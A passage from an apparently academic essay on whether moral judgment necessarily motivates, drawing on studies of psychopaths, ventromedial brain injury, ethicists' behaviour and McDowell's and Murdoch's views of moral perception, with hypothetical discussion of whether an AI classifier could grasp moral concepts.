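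The distinction also leaves much of the philosophical dispute unresolved. If a belief counts as thick partly because it involves emotion or motivation, it is hardly surprising that people think someone without motivation lacks it. Noncognitivists make the more controversial claim that no one could have even a thin belief that an act is wrong without the feeling that usually goes with it.

### What do people's answers settle?

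Neither side can now say that its view is obvious to anyone who understands moral words. Smith could reply that people's first reactions to a story don't reveal everything their concepts commit them to. Someone may say that John understands that killing is wrong, but still be committed to thinking that John's judgment lacks something essential. The fetishism argument was supposed to show that we have such a commitment, and whether it succeeds doesn't depend on how many people say that John understands.

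People may also be divided because there is no single right answer. Sackris (2021) argues in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality* that we have little reason to assume that all moral judgments people make about their own conduct relate to motivation in the same way. If the relation does vary, someone could reasonably give different answers about charity and lying.

Surveys are least useful for assessing internalism as an empirical claim about the mind. Most people might call whales fish, but biologists would still have to examine whales to find out what they are. Similarly, participants could say how they would describe Anna, but not whether a human mind can work like hers, because the researchers stipulated that she goes on classifying acts as wrong without any impulse to avoid them.

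## Do psychopaths and brain-injured patients judge without being moved?

Survey researchers could stipulate that Anna had no impulse to do right, but for a real person this has to be shown with evidence. Two groups of real people seem to resemble her. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, still give ordinary answers to moral questions but no longer behave as if the answers mattered to them. Psychopaths may never have cared. To refute simple internalism, someone in either group would have to make a sincere moral judgment and have no motivation at all to act on it.

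### Patients who stopped caring

The most famous patient is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character changed after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull in 1848. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* groups him with the patients the neurologist Antonio Damasio studied, who have what his field calls "acquired sociopathy". These patients seem to keep their intelligence and ability to reason about practical problems, but make bad decisions in many parts of their lives.

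Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational*, uses brain-injured patients to present internalists with a dilemma. Internalists could weaken their thesis to little more than the claim that moral beliefs normally motivate people, which externalists also accept. Or they could keep simple internalism, but Roskies thinks the patients show that it is false, because they have moral beliefs and lack the motivation.

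Kennett and Fine defend internalism in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. Roskies (2006) lists their objections in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*: the people in question may lack moral concepts, may make only inverted-commas judgments, or may be motivated after all. It is hard to believe that a man who used the word "wrong" competently for forty years no longer understands it after an injury that left his other knowledge intact. It would be just as odd if he had moral views of his own until the injury and only reported other people's afterwards. But he may well have some motivation left, which is all that simple internalism requires.

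Michael Cholbi agrees with Roskies that the patients understand moral concepts, reason normally, are not merely reporting what other people call wrong, and are not motivated. But he doubts that they believe what they say. He argues that a person can reason well about morality even if she believes only conditional claims, such as that if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them. Roskies replies that she could not work out from these claims alone how to answer a psychologist who asks whether selling people is wrong. To give the usual answer, she has to start from the claim that enslaving people is wrong. Cholbi suggests that she merely supposes this, but he would then have to explain how an injury turned her moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

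Cholbi also argues that the patients' behavior should count against what they say, because people characteristically act on their beliefs. Roskies thinks this argument fails on either of two readings. If Cholbi means that everyone with a moral belief has the matching motivation, he is assuming internalism, which is the view in dispute. If he means that most people do, the patients may be exceptions.

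Finally, Cholbi claims that the patients are bad at working out what other people believe, and that people use the same ability to identify their own beliefs. He concludes that we should not trust what the patients report about themselves. Roskies answers that their known difficulty is in recognising emotions from faces and voices. Besides, a person can know that she has a belief without having grounds to attribute it to anyone else. Fermat, for example, knew that he believed his last theorem, though he had no grounds for thinking that anybody else did.

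Roskies seems to be right that the patients have moral beliefs, although these may not be entirely normal. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of research on brain injury, they usually answer moral dilemmas as other people do, but they are more willing to endorse killing someone with their own hands to save several others. They also tend to ignore intentions and judge attempted and accidental harms mainly by their outcomes. But someone with unusual views about killing can still have ordinary beliefs about theft.

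It is harder to show that any of his moral beliefs leaves him completely unmoved. The same review reports that when patients consider killing one person to save several, they have weaker skin-conductance responses than usual (slight changes in sweating that accompany emotional arousal). But a person could have a weak tendency to act without sweating more. The patients are not generally unfeeling, either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes research in which these patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, although this cost them money. They may have acted only out of resentment at their own bad treatment, but that resentment still motivated them.

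Judgments about imaginary cases are also weak evidence of what a patient thinks he ought to do himself. He may tell a psychologist that a man in a story ought to keep a promise, then break one of his own a week later. He may not have thought about his own promise at all, so breaking it would not show that he judged he ought to keep it and was unmoved.

Even if a patient were completely unmoved, other kinds of internalism could still be true. Conditional internalists can say that the injury has made him abnormal or irrational, though Roskies would probably find their thesis too weak to be interesting. Deferred internalists can say that his moral beliefs once moved him. Psychopaths are a bigger problem for deferred internalism, at least in its personal version, if they make moral judgments and have never cared.

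### Can psychopaths tell a moral rule from a convention?

Psychologists describe psychopaths as callous, dishonest and impulsive, with little empathy or guilt. Researchers often diagnose psychopathy with a checklist, and the usual threshold is 30 points out of 40. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern diagnosis, wrote that one patient was like a colour-blind man who could repeat the right words without understanding them. Smith compared amoralists with a blind woman for a similar reason. Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* lists Smith among the many philosophers who have denied that psychopaths make moral judgments as other people do.

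Much of the evidence for this came from the moral/conventional task, which psychologists first used with children. An experimenter describes acts that break a rule, such as talking in class or hitting another child, and asks whether each would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three usually say that talking would be all right but hitting would not. People also tend to call moral violations more serious, and to say they are wrong because somebody gets hurt.

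In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths confined in a treatment facility. Blair expected them to treat moral rules like conventions. Instead, they tended to say that breaking even a conventional rule would be wrong whatever anyone in authority said. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed, but Levy (2013) observes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the answers might also mean that psychopaths see every rule as a moral one. The study became very influential, although Sackris points out that only six of the ten psychopaths failed to distinguish moral from conventional rules in the usual way.

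Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce the result. In *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, Dolan and Fullam compared 45 boys with high psychopathy scores, 31 with medium scores and 39 with low ones. Levy reports that the high-scoring boys could tell moral from conventional violations but did not reliably do so by asking whether an authority could permit the act.

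Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, redesigned the task so that prisoners could not make themselves look reformed by calling every act wrong. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of violations, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify those. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

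Levy objects that this changed the question. Blair's participants said what they themselves thought, whereas the prisoners had to predict which acts most people would call wrong regardless of the rules. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, as we might expect if they were working out how others use moral words. Prisoners' total checklist scores made no difference, but those who scored high on the part that measures lack of feeling did worse.

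So a psychopath could do well on the new task because he knows that the acts are wrong and doesn't care, or because he is good at making inverted-commas judgments. Levy thinks that psychopaths make inverted-commas judgments, at least about harm, and his argument doesn't rely on internalism. He predicts that psychopaths with no reason to make a good impression would deny that some moral rules are binding on them. Such denials would be better evidence than their scores on either version of the task.

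The task may not be a good test of moral understanding. Levy notes that boxers can waive their right not to be punched, and that blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour is plausibly worse than pinching someone. A person could therefore sort rules differently from most people without being confused about morality.

### How unusual are their moral judgments?

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of 23 studies, with 4,376 participants, that used two other kinds of test. In sacrificial dilemmas, people decide whether to harm one person to save several. In tests of moral reasoning, they typically rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife, and score higher if they favour general principles over self-interest.

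The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that psychopathy accounted for, about 2.6% and 1%. This is far too little to support the idea that psychopaths have no grasp of morality. A weak average correlation could still hide a serious deficit in extreme cases, because some participants were students and other people who merely had more or fewer psychopathic traits.

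It is also unclear whether the atypical answers are mistakes. In a sacrificial dilemma, the atypical answer is the "utilitarian" one, which is to sacrifice one person to save more. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that people may give this answer because they care more about saving lives or because they mind causing harm less. The second reason is more likely for psychopaths, given what else we know about them.

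The wording of the question may also matter. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave ten moral dilemmas to 102 French university students. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system can divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether diverting the fumes would be acceptable and, separately, whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would make such sacrifices, but no more likely to say that the sacrifices were acceptable. With each ten extra points on the scale for emotional and interpersonal traits, the odds of a student saying they would make the sacrifice rose by about half.

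Tassy and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the conflict between earlier results, because researchers who asked "Would you?" had found differences, while those who asked for an evaluation had not. Researchers still do not always separate the two questions. PsyPost's *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths* describes an experiment on clinically diagnosed patients in which the question about whether an act was permissible began "Would you".

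A French student who thinks it acceptable to divert the fumes, and would do so, is not going against her judgment. A student who thinks it acceptable but could not bring herself to do it has a larger gap between judgment and choice, and she is the one with fewer psychopathic traits. The results therefore don't show that students with more of these traits are small-scale amoralists, whose judgments are normal but do not affect their choices. The traits may just weaken an aversion to killing that does not depend on moral judgment. The evidence is also modest, because the participants were not diagnosed psychopaths, the choices were imaginary, and a result this strong would occur about one time in twenty even if total psychopathy scores made no difference to choices.

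Gawronski and Ng discuss a study that bears more directly on whether people with psychopathic traits know society's standards and disregard them. The researchers asked participants for their own judgments about dilemmas and, separately, for the judgments they thought society would make. Levy accuses Aharoni and colleagues of conflating the two. If people with psychopathic traits knew society's standards but disregarded them, only their own judgments should be unusual, whereas ignorance should also make their ideas about society's judgments unusual. Gawronski and Ng report that both ignorance and disregard play a role.

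Having unusual moral views does not make someone an amoralist, though. If a man sincerely thinks there is nothing wrong with breaking a promise and breaks one cheerfully, his motivation fits his judgment. Externalists need someone who thinks breaking the promise is wrong and is still unmoved, and the more psychopaths' moral views differ from other people's, the fewer psychopaths may fit that description.

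Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues doubt that psychopaths' moral judgment is impaired. Sackris reports that their 2020 review of 25 years of research found diagnosed psychopaths and controls "equally capable" of moral judgment. This is a good reason to reject the view that psychopaths are blind to morality, but people who are equally capable of moral judgment can still judge differently. The later dilemma research also draws heavily on students and online volunteers, whereas Larsen and colleagues reviewed studies of clinical psychopaths, so the two sets of findings do not directly conflict.

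### Judging what one does not feel

The differences may be largest when a judgment depends on appreciating what a victim feels. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, asked 40 people how acceptable it would be to say things like "You better watch your back" to someone. Those with more psychopathic traits found frightening remarks more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35), but they did not reliably attach less importance to harm. This seems to be partly because they were less likely to expect such remarks to frighten them. Two further studies linked the traits to judgments about causing fear, but hardly at all to judgments about physical harm.

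Cardinale and Marsh quote an imprisoned sex offender who knew that his victims were frightened but did not understand why this mattered. "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant," he said. He seems to have lacked more than motivation, because he did not appreciate how bad fear was for them. Still, a person can learn that stabbing people is wrong without imagining being stabbed, which may be why judgments about physical harm are closer to normal.

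Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) also found that psychopaths were more inclined than other offenders to call accidental harm permissible, and suggest that this is because psychopaths fail to appreciate the victim's experience. Patients with ventromedial damage, by contrast, pay too much attention to outcomes, so the two groups do not seem to share a single defect of moral judgment.

Psychopaths may also feel more than we suppose. *What can philosophers learn from psychopathy* cites four studies in which psychopaths reported normal concern for other people, and only one in which some reported less. We might reasonably suspect that they were lying, since habitual lying is one of the diagnostic criteria. But that gives us equal reason to be careful with psychopaths who say they know they did wrong.

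### Somewhere in between

In 2016, the philosopher Victor Kumar tried to decide whether psychopaths make moral judgments, without first assuming either internalism or externalism. He proposes treating moral judgment as a natural kind, like water, so that we can find out what it is by studying how it works. He thinks its characteristic features are largely those that the moral/conventional task measures, such as treating a rule as serious and independent of authority. On this view, psychopaths have a partial capacity for moral judgment and make what Kumar, as Sackris quotes him, calls "proto moral judgments".

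Kumar concludes that psychopaths are not counterexamples to internalism, but he does not think this vindicates internalism, because it cannot explain their moral deficits. This complaint seems fair, since internalism does not explain how a boy who grows up with little concern for others comes to understand only some of what makes acts wrong.

The weak point in Kumar's argument is the evidence that psychopaths are impaired. If they can distinguish moral rules from conventions as well as anyone, as the failed replications suggest, then they make full moral judgments by Kumar's own test. Sackris objects, more basically, that moral judgments are probably not a natural kind, because people seem to make them with general abilities and to use different abilities for different moral questions.

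### Does a lack of feeling damage judgment, motivation or both?

Psychopathy and brain injury probably impair both moral judgment and motivation, but motivation more. Patients injured as adults keep most of their moral opinions while their conduct deteriorates badly, and psychopaths' opinions differ from other people's much less than their behaviour does. This favours externalists, who expect that people can make moral judgments without being motivated by them. But nobody has identified a particular moral judgment that a patient or psychopath sincerely made with no motivation at all to act on it, so simple internalists can still defend their view.

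The effect on moral judgment may also depend on when a person loses the feeling. Roskies thinks that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. Similarly, a patient with damage to the hippocampus cannot form new memories of facts and events but still knows who he is. She cites a 1999 study as evidence that people who suffered ventromedial damage early in life could not learn moral concepts. If she is right, feeling helps people learn what is wrong, even if they can later do without it. Psychopaths complicate this explanation, because they seem to learn a good deal of morality with little empathy. Levy suggests they may do this by noticing which acts other people call wrong.

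Psychopaths and brain-injured patients did not learn morality from words alone. A psychopath was once a child who wanted things, got hurt, resented unfair treatment and had to live with people who expected him to keep his promises. An unmoved AI system has no such history. The fact that a patient kept his moral beliefs after an injury therefore does not show that a system without feelings could acquire them. Children with early brain damage failed to learn moral concepts, but this does not show that such a system couldn't learn them, since it learns in a very different way.

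## Does it take virtue to see what matters morally?

The imprisoned sex offender who noticed his victims' fear but could not see why it mattered seems to have lacked understanding as well as a motive. John McDowell similarly holds that virtuous people act well because of how they see a situation, and that anyone who knows the same facts but does not respond as they would does not see it in quite the same way. If he is right, an unmoved system's indifference would be a kind of ignorance.

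### Two views of the same colleague

Priya and Owen share an office with Marek. Both know that his wife left him in March, that he eats lunch at his desk and stays until nine, and that he has twice sent out a report with pages missing. If asked whether Marek was upset, both would say yes. On Friday afternoon, Owen thinks about who should check the next report. Priya thinks somebody ought to talk to Marek before he goes home alone, and she asks him to come for a walk. Owen would agree that colleagues should look after each other, but Marek's distress doesn't stand out to him from the other things he knows about Marek.

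A Humean would say that Priya and Owen have the same information, but Priya also has a desire that Owen lacks. McDowell rejected this account in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?", a 1978 reply to Philippa Foot. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, explains that for McDowell, a morally competent person and an incompetent one conceive of the situation differently, and the competent person's conception can be enough to move her. We can still say that Priya wants to comfort Marek, but her desire results from seeing his distress as a reason to comfort him. Owen need not be irrational, but he has failed to see a reason that is there.

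In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) goes further and identifies virtue with this ability to see. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it, and she doesn't do so from blind instinct, the way a lioness defends her cubs. Her reason is that the situation requires it, so she must be aware that it does. If she also needed an incentive, such as a good reputation, she would not be acting out of kindness. Her sensitivity to what situations require therefore explains all her kind actions. Since kindness is whatever explains them, McDowell concludes that her kindness is this sensitivity. The sensitivity has to cover more than people's feelings, because one person's rights sometimes matter more than another person's being upset. So McDowell thinks nobody can be fully kind without being fair, or fully have any one virtue without having them all.

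Humeans will reply that Priya's awareness is two things, a plain belief about Marek and a desire. McDowell asks which desire it could be. Suppose a man misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. His concern for his friends explains why he stays with his friend, but it would explain this equally well if he thought he ought to be somewhere else. To explain why a virtuous person acts on this concern rather than another, we have to mention her whole conception of how to live. McDowell argues that nobody can write this conception down as a set of rules, because however careful the rules are, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. We understand her conception only by grasping which facts strike her as important in particular cases. So we cannot describe the desire separately from the perception.

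Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, gives a Humean explanation of the same experiences. He compares a hungry person who sees ripe strawberries with a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg. Hunger draws attention to the strawberries and ways of getting them, and kindness draws attention to the injured man and ways of calling an ambulance. The hungry person gets impatient with a slow queue, and the kind person with a phone that is slow to start. Both respond more strongly to vivid details, such as the redness of the fruit or the man's moans. Everyone explains hunger by a desire, so Sinhababu thinks it simpler to explain kindness the same way. He also points out that people can't write down rules for whom they find sexually attractive, and that the obvious explanation is that they have many complicated desires.

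Sinhababu is right that a desire may be a separate state from any belief even if nobody can say exactly what it is a desire for. But his explanation, like McDowell's, puts Priya's concern before her judgment. If desire directs attention, her concern is part of why she noticed that there was anything to judge. This matters for Smith's comparison between amoralists and blind people, which seemed weak partly because motivation usually follows a moral judgment and does not help anyone reach it.

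### Learning to look

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, whom McDowell cites, was interested in how people come to see each other better. In her best-known example, a mother-in-law, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but vulgar and undignified, though M always behaves beautifully towards her. Then M begins to suspect that she is being snobbish and narrow-minded. She considers D again, carefully and fairly, and gradually comes to find her refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Murdoch thinks that M has made moral progress, even though her behaviour has not changed.

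Murdoch called what M does attention, an idea she took from Simone Weil. *Analysis of Iris Murdoch's Novels* (2019) quotes her description of it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". According to *Iris Murdoch*, a study of her moral and political thought, she identified goodness with an ability to see people undistorted by one's fears, expectations or wishes about them.

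Love does not obviously make people see more accurately. Parents who adore their children often overlook their faults, and M may have become more indulgent rather than more perceptive. On Murdoch's description, the gaze must be both loving and just, but M could be mistaken about whether hers is. An unmoved system would at least have no snobbery or jealousy of its own to overcome, though it might have learned other people's. But lacking these distortions would not be enough to make it see what Priya sees, since Owen has no grudge against Marek and still misses what matters.

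In *Moral perception and particularity*, Lawrence Blum criticizes moral philosophers for concentrating on rules, choices and obligations, and so neglecting how a situation comes to have a particular character for a particular person. Owen's failure is easy to miss if we look only at choices, because he never considers whether to talk to Marek. It would also be hard for a reliable adviser to correct. If Owen described his Friday to a chatbot, he would probably ask who should check the report, and he might get an excellent answer. But to help him see what he had missed, the chatbot would have to pick out Marek's lunches and late evenings from the details Owen happened to mention.

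People can sometimes get others to see what they have missed. Bakhurst imagines that Harry is about to lay off Anthony, and Sukaina tells him this would be wrong because it would harm Anthony. If Harry is unconvinced, she can remind him that Anthony has dependents and will struggle to find another job. McDowell thinks this kind of talk can be a real appeal to reason even when it doesn't amount to proof. Sinhababu's account suggests that such talk has a limit, since more vivid descriptions of suffering have little effect on callous people.

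### When other reasons go quiet

McDowell takes from Aristotle a distinction between virtue and mere self-control. A self-controlled soldier weighs the danger against the need to hold his position, feels inclined to run, and stays. A courageous soldier also cares about his life, but in this situation he does not see the danger as any reason to leave. McDowell says the requirement to stay silences the competing reason rather than outweighing it. He needs this idea because, if virtuous people only gave some reasons more weight, a selfish person might see everything they see and weigh it differently.

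Critics object that nobody is like this, or that someone who feels the attraction of adultery and resists it is at least as admirable as someone who sees no attraction. Bakhurst replies that McDowell's virtuous person can vividly understand the attraction and still see no reason to give in to it. McDowell also doesn't think that moral reasons always silence others. If a defendant is innocent, the convenience of convicting him is no reason at all to do so, but a person may have good non-moral reasons to tell a trivial lie. In *Virtuous Construal in Defense of Silencing*, Denise Vigani also argues that silencing happens less often than critics assume, so virtuous people need not be detached or unfeeling.

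Even so, a person can have a reason to do something without being tempted to do it. A woman who gives up a long-planned trip to sit with a dying friend may not be tempted to go, but it would be strange to say that the trip had stopped being worth anything. She can reasonably be sad about missing it. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that anyone who accepts that virtue can involve a real loss has no principled reason to deny that a virtuous person can also feel torn.

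Sinhababu argues that silencing requires no special perception, because people don't weigh things they know they won't get. Someone who has paid for a week in Lisbon stops comparing beaches elsewhere, although those beaches are as good as they were. Similarly, the courageous soldier may have decided long ago not to desert, so he no longer considers the advantages of deserting. On this explanation, silencing is an effect of commitment. Priya hasn't made any decision about Marek, but a long-standing commitment to her friends could have the same effect. An indifferent colleague could then see everything she sees and lack only the commitment. This fits Svavarsdóttir's suggestion that internalists mistake a truth about moral commitment for a truth about moral judgment.

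### Seeing clearly and doing nothing

Suppose that, the following Friday, Priya knows that Marek needs company but goes to see a film, and feels guilty throughout. She seems to see exactly what a better person would see. McDowell follows Aristotle in saying that she sees it only in a way, because her desire to watch the film has clouded her appreciation of it. He accepts that people can act against their better judgment without any clouding. He claims only that nobody can fully share the virtuous person's view, in which the film is no reason at all, and still find the film tempting.

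This protects the view from counterexamples but makes it less informative. McDowell says that we can understand the relevant kind of salience only as seeing something as a reason that silences all others. If seeing Marek's distress in this way partly consists in not counting the film as a reason, it is unsurprising that the film does not tempt anyone who sees his distress that way.

In *Virtue as knowledge*, Little (1997) defends the view that virtue is knowledge against objections from the philosophy of mind. One familiar argument for the Humean theory is that people with the same beliefs are often motivated differently, which should not happen if beliefs were enough to motivate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to both Little and McDowell a view that avoids this argument. On this view, the moral beliefs that necessarily motivate are those tied to a complete conception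 of the situation, in light of an understanding of how to live. Priya at the cinema may therefore share a virtuous person's belief that she ought to be with Marek without sharing the whole conception. Patrick's sincere judgment that he ought to help the persecuted stranger can likewise be a moral judgment, though he does not fully understand what he is judging.

If Patrick fails to see what matters morally, he should be making some mistake besides being indifferent. Otherwise, saying that he fails to see it only redescribes his indifference. People who act badly often do make such mistakes. At the cinema, Priya may tell herself that Marek would rather be alone. But the depressed woman in Mele's example could know what her family needs as well as she ever did. When she recovers, she may feel only that she can act on that knowledge again, not that she has discovered anything about them.

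Cruel people are a more serious problem for McDowell, because some of them are expert at noticing suffering. Sinhababu mentions that a callous person might ignore the injured pedestrian or consider robbing him. Someone who considers robbing him has noticed that he is helpless. A con artist who preys on widows has to recognise grief that their own children miss, and a torturer has to work out what a particular prisoner fears most. McDowell can rightly say that they do not see the suffering as a reason to relieve it, but they may detect it as accurately as anyone.

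These examples suggest that noticing suffering requires some interest in it, though not necessarily a kind one, and that people with different interests notice different things. The con artist looks for lonely women with savings, so he has no reason to notice that the woman next door, who has no savings, is lonelier. To notice everything a kind person notices, he would need to gain from it in all the same cases, and it is hard to think of a crime that would reward him for that. But developers create roughly this incentive when they train a system to match the judgments of kind people.

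### Could an outsider keep up?

McDowell's 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" is about thick concepts, such as cruelty and tactlessness, which seem both to describe and to evaluate. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that noncognitivists think they can separate the description from the evaluation. If they are right, an outsider could learn which acts a community calls tactless by learning the description and ignoring the community's disapproval.

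It is tactless to congratulate a friend on losing weight when she is ill, to ask a couple at a party why they have no children, or to give a new neighbour a present so expensive that he cannot return the favour. These acts have no obvious physical feature in common, and very similar acts are often fine, so it is difficult to find a description that picks out the tactless ones. A person who understands why people mind being hurt or embarrassed can recognise new examples, but someone who had only memorised the list would not know what to look for. McDowell doubts that concepts like tactlessness must always follow a pattern that outsiders could pick out without understanding the concern behind them.

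The argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two. He writes the correct numbers up to 1,000 and then continues 1,004, 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. His earlier answers did not rule this out. We are confident that other people will not do this, but McDowell denies that a hidden mental mechanism justifies our confidence. Borrowing from Stanley Cavell, he says that it rests on shared interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what. People's agreement about tactlessness rests on the same things.

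McDowell allows that an outsider can appreciate a way of thinking without sharing its concern, if that way of thinking is similar enough to her own. A historian can learn which insults were thought to call for a duel without believing that any of them did, because she knows what it is like to feel humiliated. So the argument does not imply that Eugenie lost her moral concepts when she stopped caring. It gives more reason to doubt that a system with no concerns at all has such concepts.

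Suppose developers train a classifier, a program that sorts descriptions into categories, on a million situations that kind and attentive people have labelled acceptable or wrong. Its labels do not influence anything else it does. McDowell's argument gives us good reason to doubt that the developers could have written down a rule for it to follow, but training does not require one, and the classifier may pick up a pattern too complicated for anybody to state. Particularists, who doubt that morality consists of general principles, accept something similar about people. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (Smith 2006) describes Jonathan Dancy's view that people can acquire a general competence from particular cases. McDowell would add that people can learn from so few examples only because they share a human nature. The classifier lacks that nature, but it learns from far more examples,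 all labelled by people who have it.

Comparing language models' verdicts with people's on familiar cases is a poor test of McDowell's argument, because a model could get those cases right by relying on features that usually go with wrongness. A better test would use a case that lacks those features and resembles nothing in the model's training data. In one such case, a clinic can transfer an hour of a patient's pain to a willing relative, and two sisters take turns for their dying father. One sister keeps an accurate record of the hours and presents it to the other on their father's birthday. Many people who care about families would wince at the record, even though the sister who kept it has not lied, broken a promise or caused any pain, and keeping fair accounts is usually good.

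If the classifier labelled the birthday record acceptable, it might have too little information about how sisters feel, so the developers would need a system that could also predict feelings. If that system predicted that the second sister would be hurt, and explained why, but still found nothing wrong with the record, that would be some evidence for McDowell, because the system would have the facts but miss their significance. If it instead gave the same answers as caring people in many new cases like this, it would be hard to maintain that nobody can follow moral concepts from outside. McDowell could still deny that the system understood those concepts. In a variation on Wittgenstein's example, a man writes the correct numbers after 1,000 but feels that habit has taken over from his reason, and McDowell says that we expect more of each other than correct behaviour.

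A classifier would be harder to test on cases like Murdoch's, in which everyone has so far failed to look properly. Suppose all of M's friends also find D vulgar. A classifier trained on their judgments would presumably label her vulgar too. As Marie McGinn explains in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, McDowell rejects the idea that what a community is inclined to say about a new case determines what is correct. So the classifier could predict the friends' judgments perfectly and still be wrong about D. It might do better if it learned from enough people who, like M, had reconsidered their first impressions. But M's friends could not tell that it had improved, because they would mark its new answer as a mistake.

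## What does it show when a judge fails to act on its own verdicts?

Suppose Hannah, who teaches ethics, tells her students that eating beef is wrong and then has beef stew for dinner. She has acted against her own verdict. Language models that edit files or send messages on somebody's behalf can do the same, though a classifier that only sorts descriptions cannot. The verdict may have meant nothing to a judge who acts against it, but there are other explanations.

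| Explanation | What happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Hannah sees nothing wrong with beef and says what her students expect | Her verdict changes when nobody she wants to impress is listening |
| Weakness of will | She thinks she should have had the lentils, but the stew smelled too good | She regrets it, and picks the lentils when she has to order a day ahead |
| A competing aim | Her father-in-law cooked the stew, and she cares more about not offending him | She avoids beef when he is away and eats it without regret when he is there |
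| Failure to recognise the case | It didn't occur to her that the stew had beef in it | She stops eating when somebody tells her |
| No link | She knows about the beef, but her verdict has no influence on what she eats | She eats as much beef as she would if she approved of it, even when avoiding it costs her nothing |

We can't tell from one dinner which explanation is right, because the explanations differ mainly in what they predict about other occasions. Hannah is an amoralist about beef only if the last one is right. That explanation is also the hardest to establish, since a weak influence might show up only over hundreds of meals.

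### Do ethics professors behave better?

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on eight issues, including voting, charity, blood donation and keeping in touch with one's mother. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals such as cows and pigs is morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But the three groups did not differ reliably in whether they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal.

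If these verdicts had much influence on what professors eat, a group three times as likely to condemn eating meat should eat noticeably less of it. The survey asked about a single dinner, so it could have missed a small influence. Someone can also think it's bad to eat meat regularly and still eat it occasionally.

The results on email suggest that people may not notice when they fail to act on their moral judgments. A large majority of professors condemned neglecting students' emails, and a similarly large majority claimed to answer at least 95% of them. The researchers then sent them three emails that looked like queries from students. Professors' moral views correlated with how many emails they claimed to answer, but did not reliably predict whether they answered these three. Even the reply rates they claimed were weak predictors at best. Many of them probably thought they were living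 up to their standards.

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) take such findings to challenge the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over people's moral lives. Ethicists do hold stricter opinions about meat, so reasoning may have changed their opinions but not what they eat, though people who already disapprove of meat may also be more likely to go into ethics. Schwitzgebel and Rust report in *The Behavior of Ethicists* that ethicists were neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on the attitudes they expressed, so the studies don't show that ethicists are unusually hypocritical.

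### Acting better than one's verdict

Huckleberry Finn has a gap of the opposite kind, since he believes he ought to turn Jim in but doesn't do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly calls this "inverse akrasia" (akrasia is Greek for weakness of will), according to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly suggests that Huck is moved by his gradual discovery of Jim's humanity. If so, he does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, while believing that it is wrong.

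In a less dramatic example from Arpaly, Ted thinks that drinking, gambling and sex are immoral, and concludes that he is "not a moral guy". He cares about his friends being happy and about leaving other people alone. When his friend Clarissa is in crisis, he buys her a drink to help her relax and talk, although he believes that this is immoral. Some philosophers would say that Ted isn't thinking about morality if these are his examples of wrongdoing. Arpaly replies that Kant thought it wrong to sell one's hair, and nobody concludes that Kant was writing about something else.

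Whether Huck deserves credit is more controversial. Arpaly argues that he can't if the desire to do right as such is what makes an act admirable. On that view, someone who honestly but mistakenly believes she is doing right is not to blame. By the same reasoning, someone who honestly believes he is doing wrong should get no credit, just as a woman gets none for giving a man vitamins she believes are poison.

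Arpaly also imagines Deirdre, a good person whom a clever teacher convinces that morality requires something she has always rightly refused to do. She still refuses, because she cares directly about the people it would hurt. She is far from indifferent, even though acting against her new verdict might seem to show that moral judgment has no link to motivation. So before we call someone an amoralist for acting against her verdicts, we should check whether her choices respond to what those verdicts ought to be about, as Deirdre's respond to the harm to others.

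### What would count as motivation in a language model?

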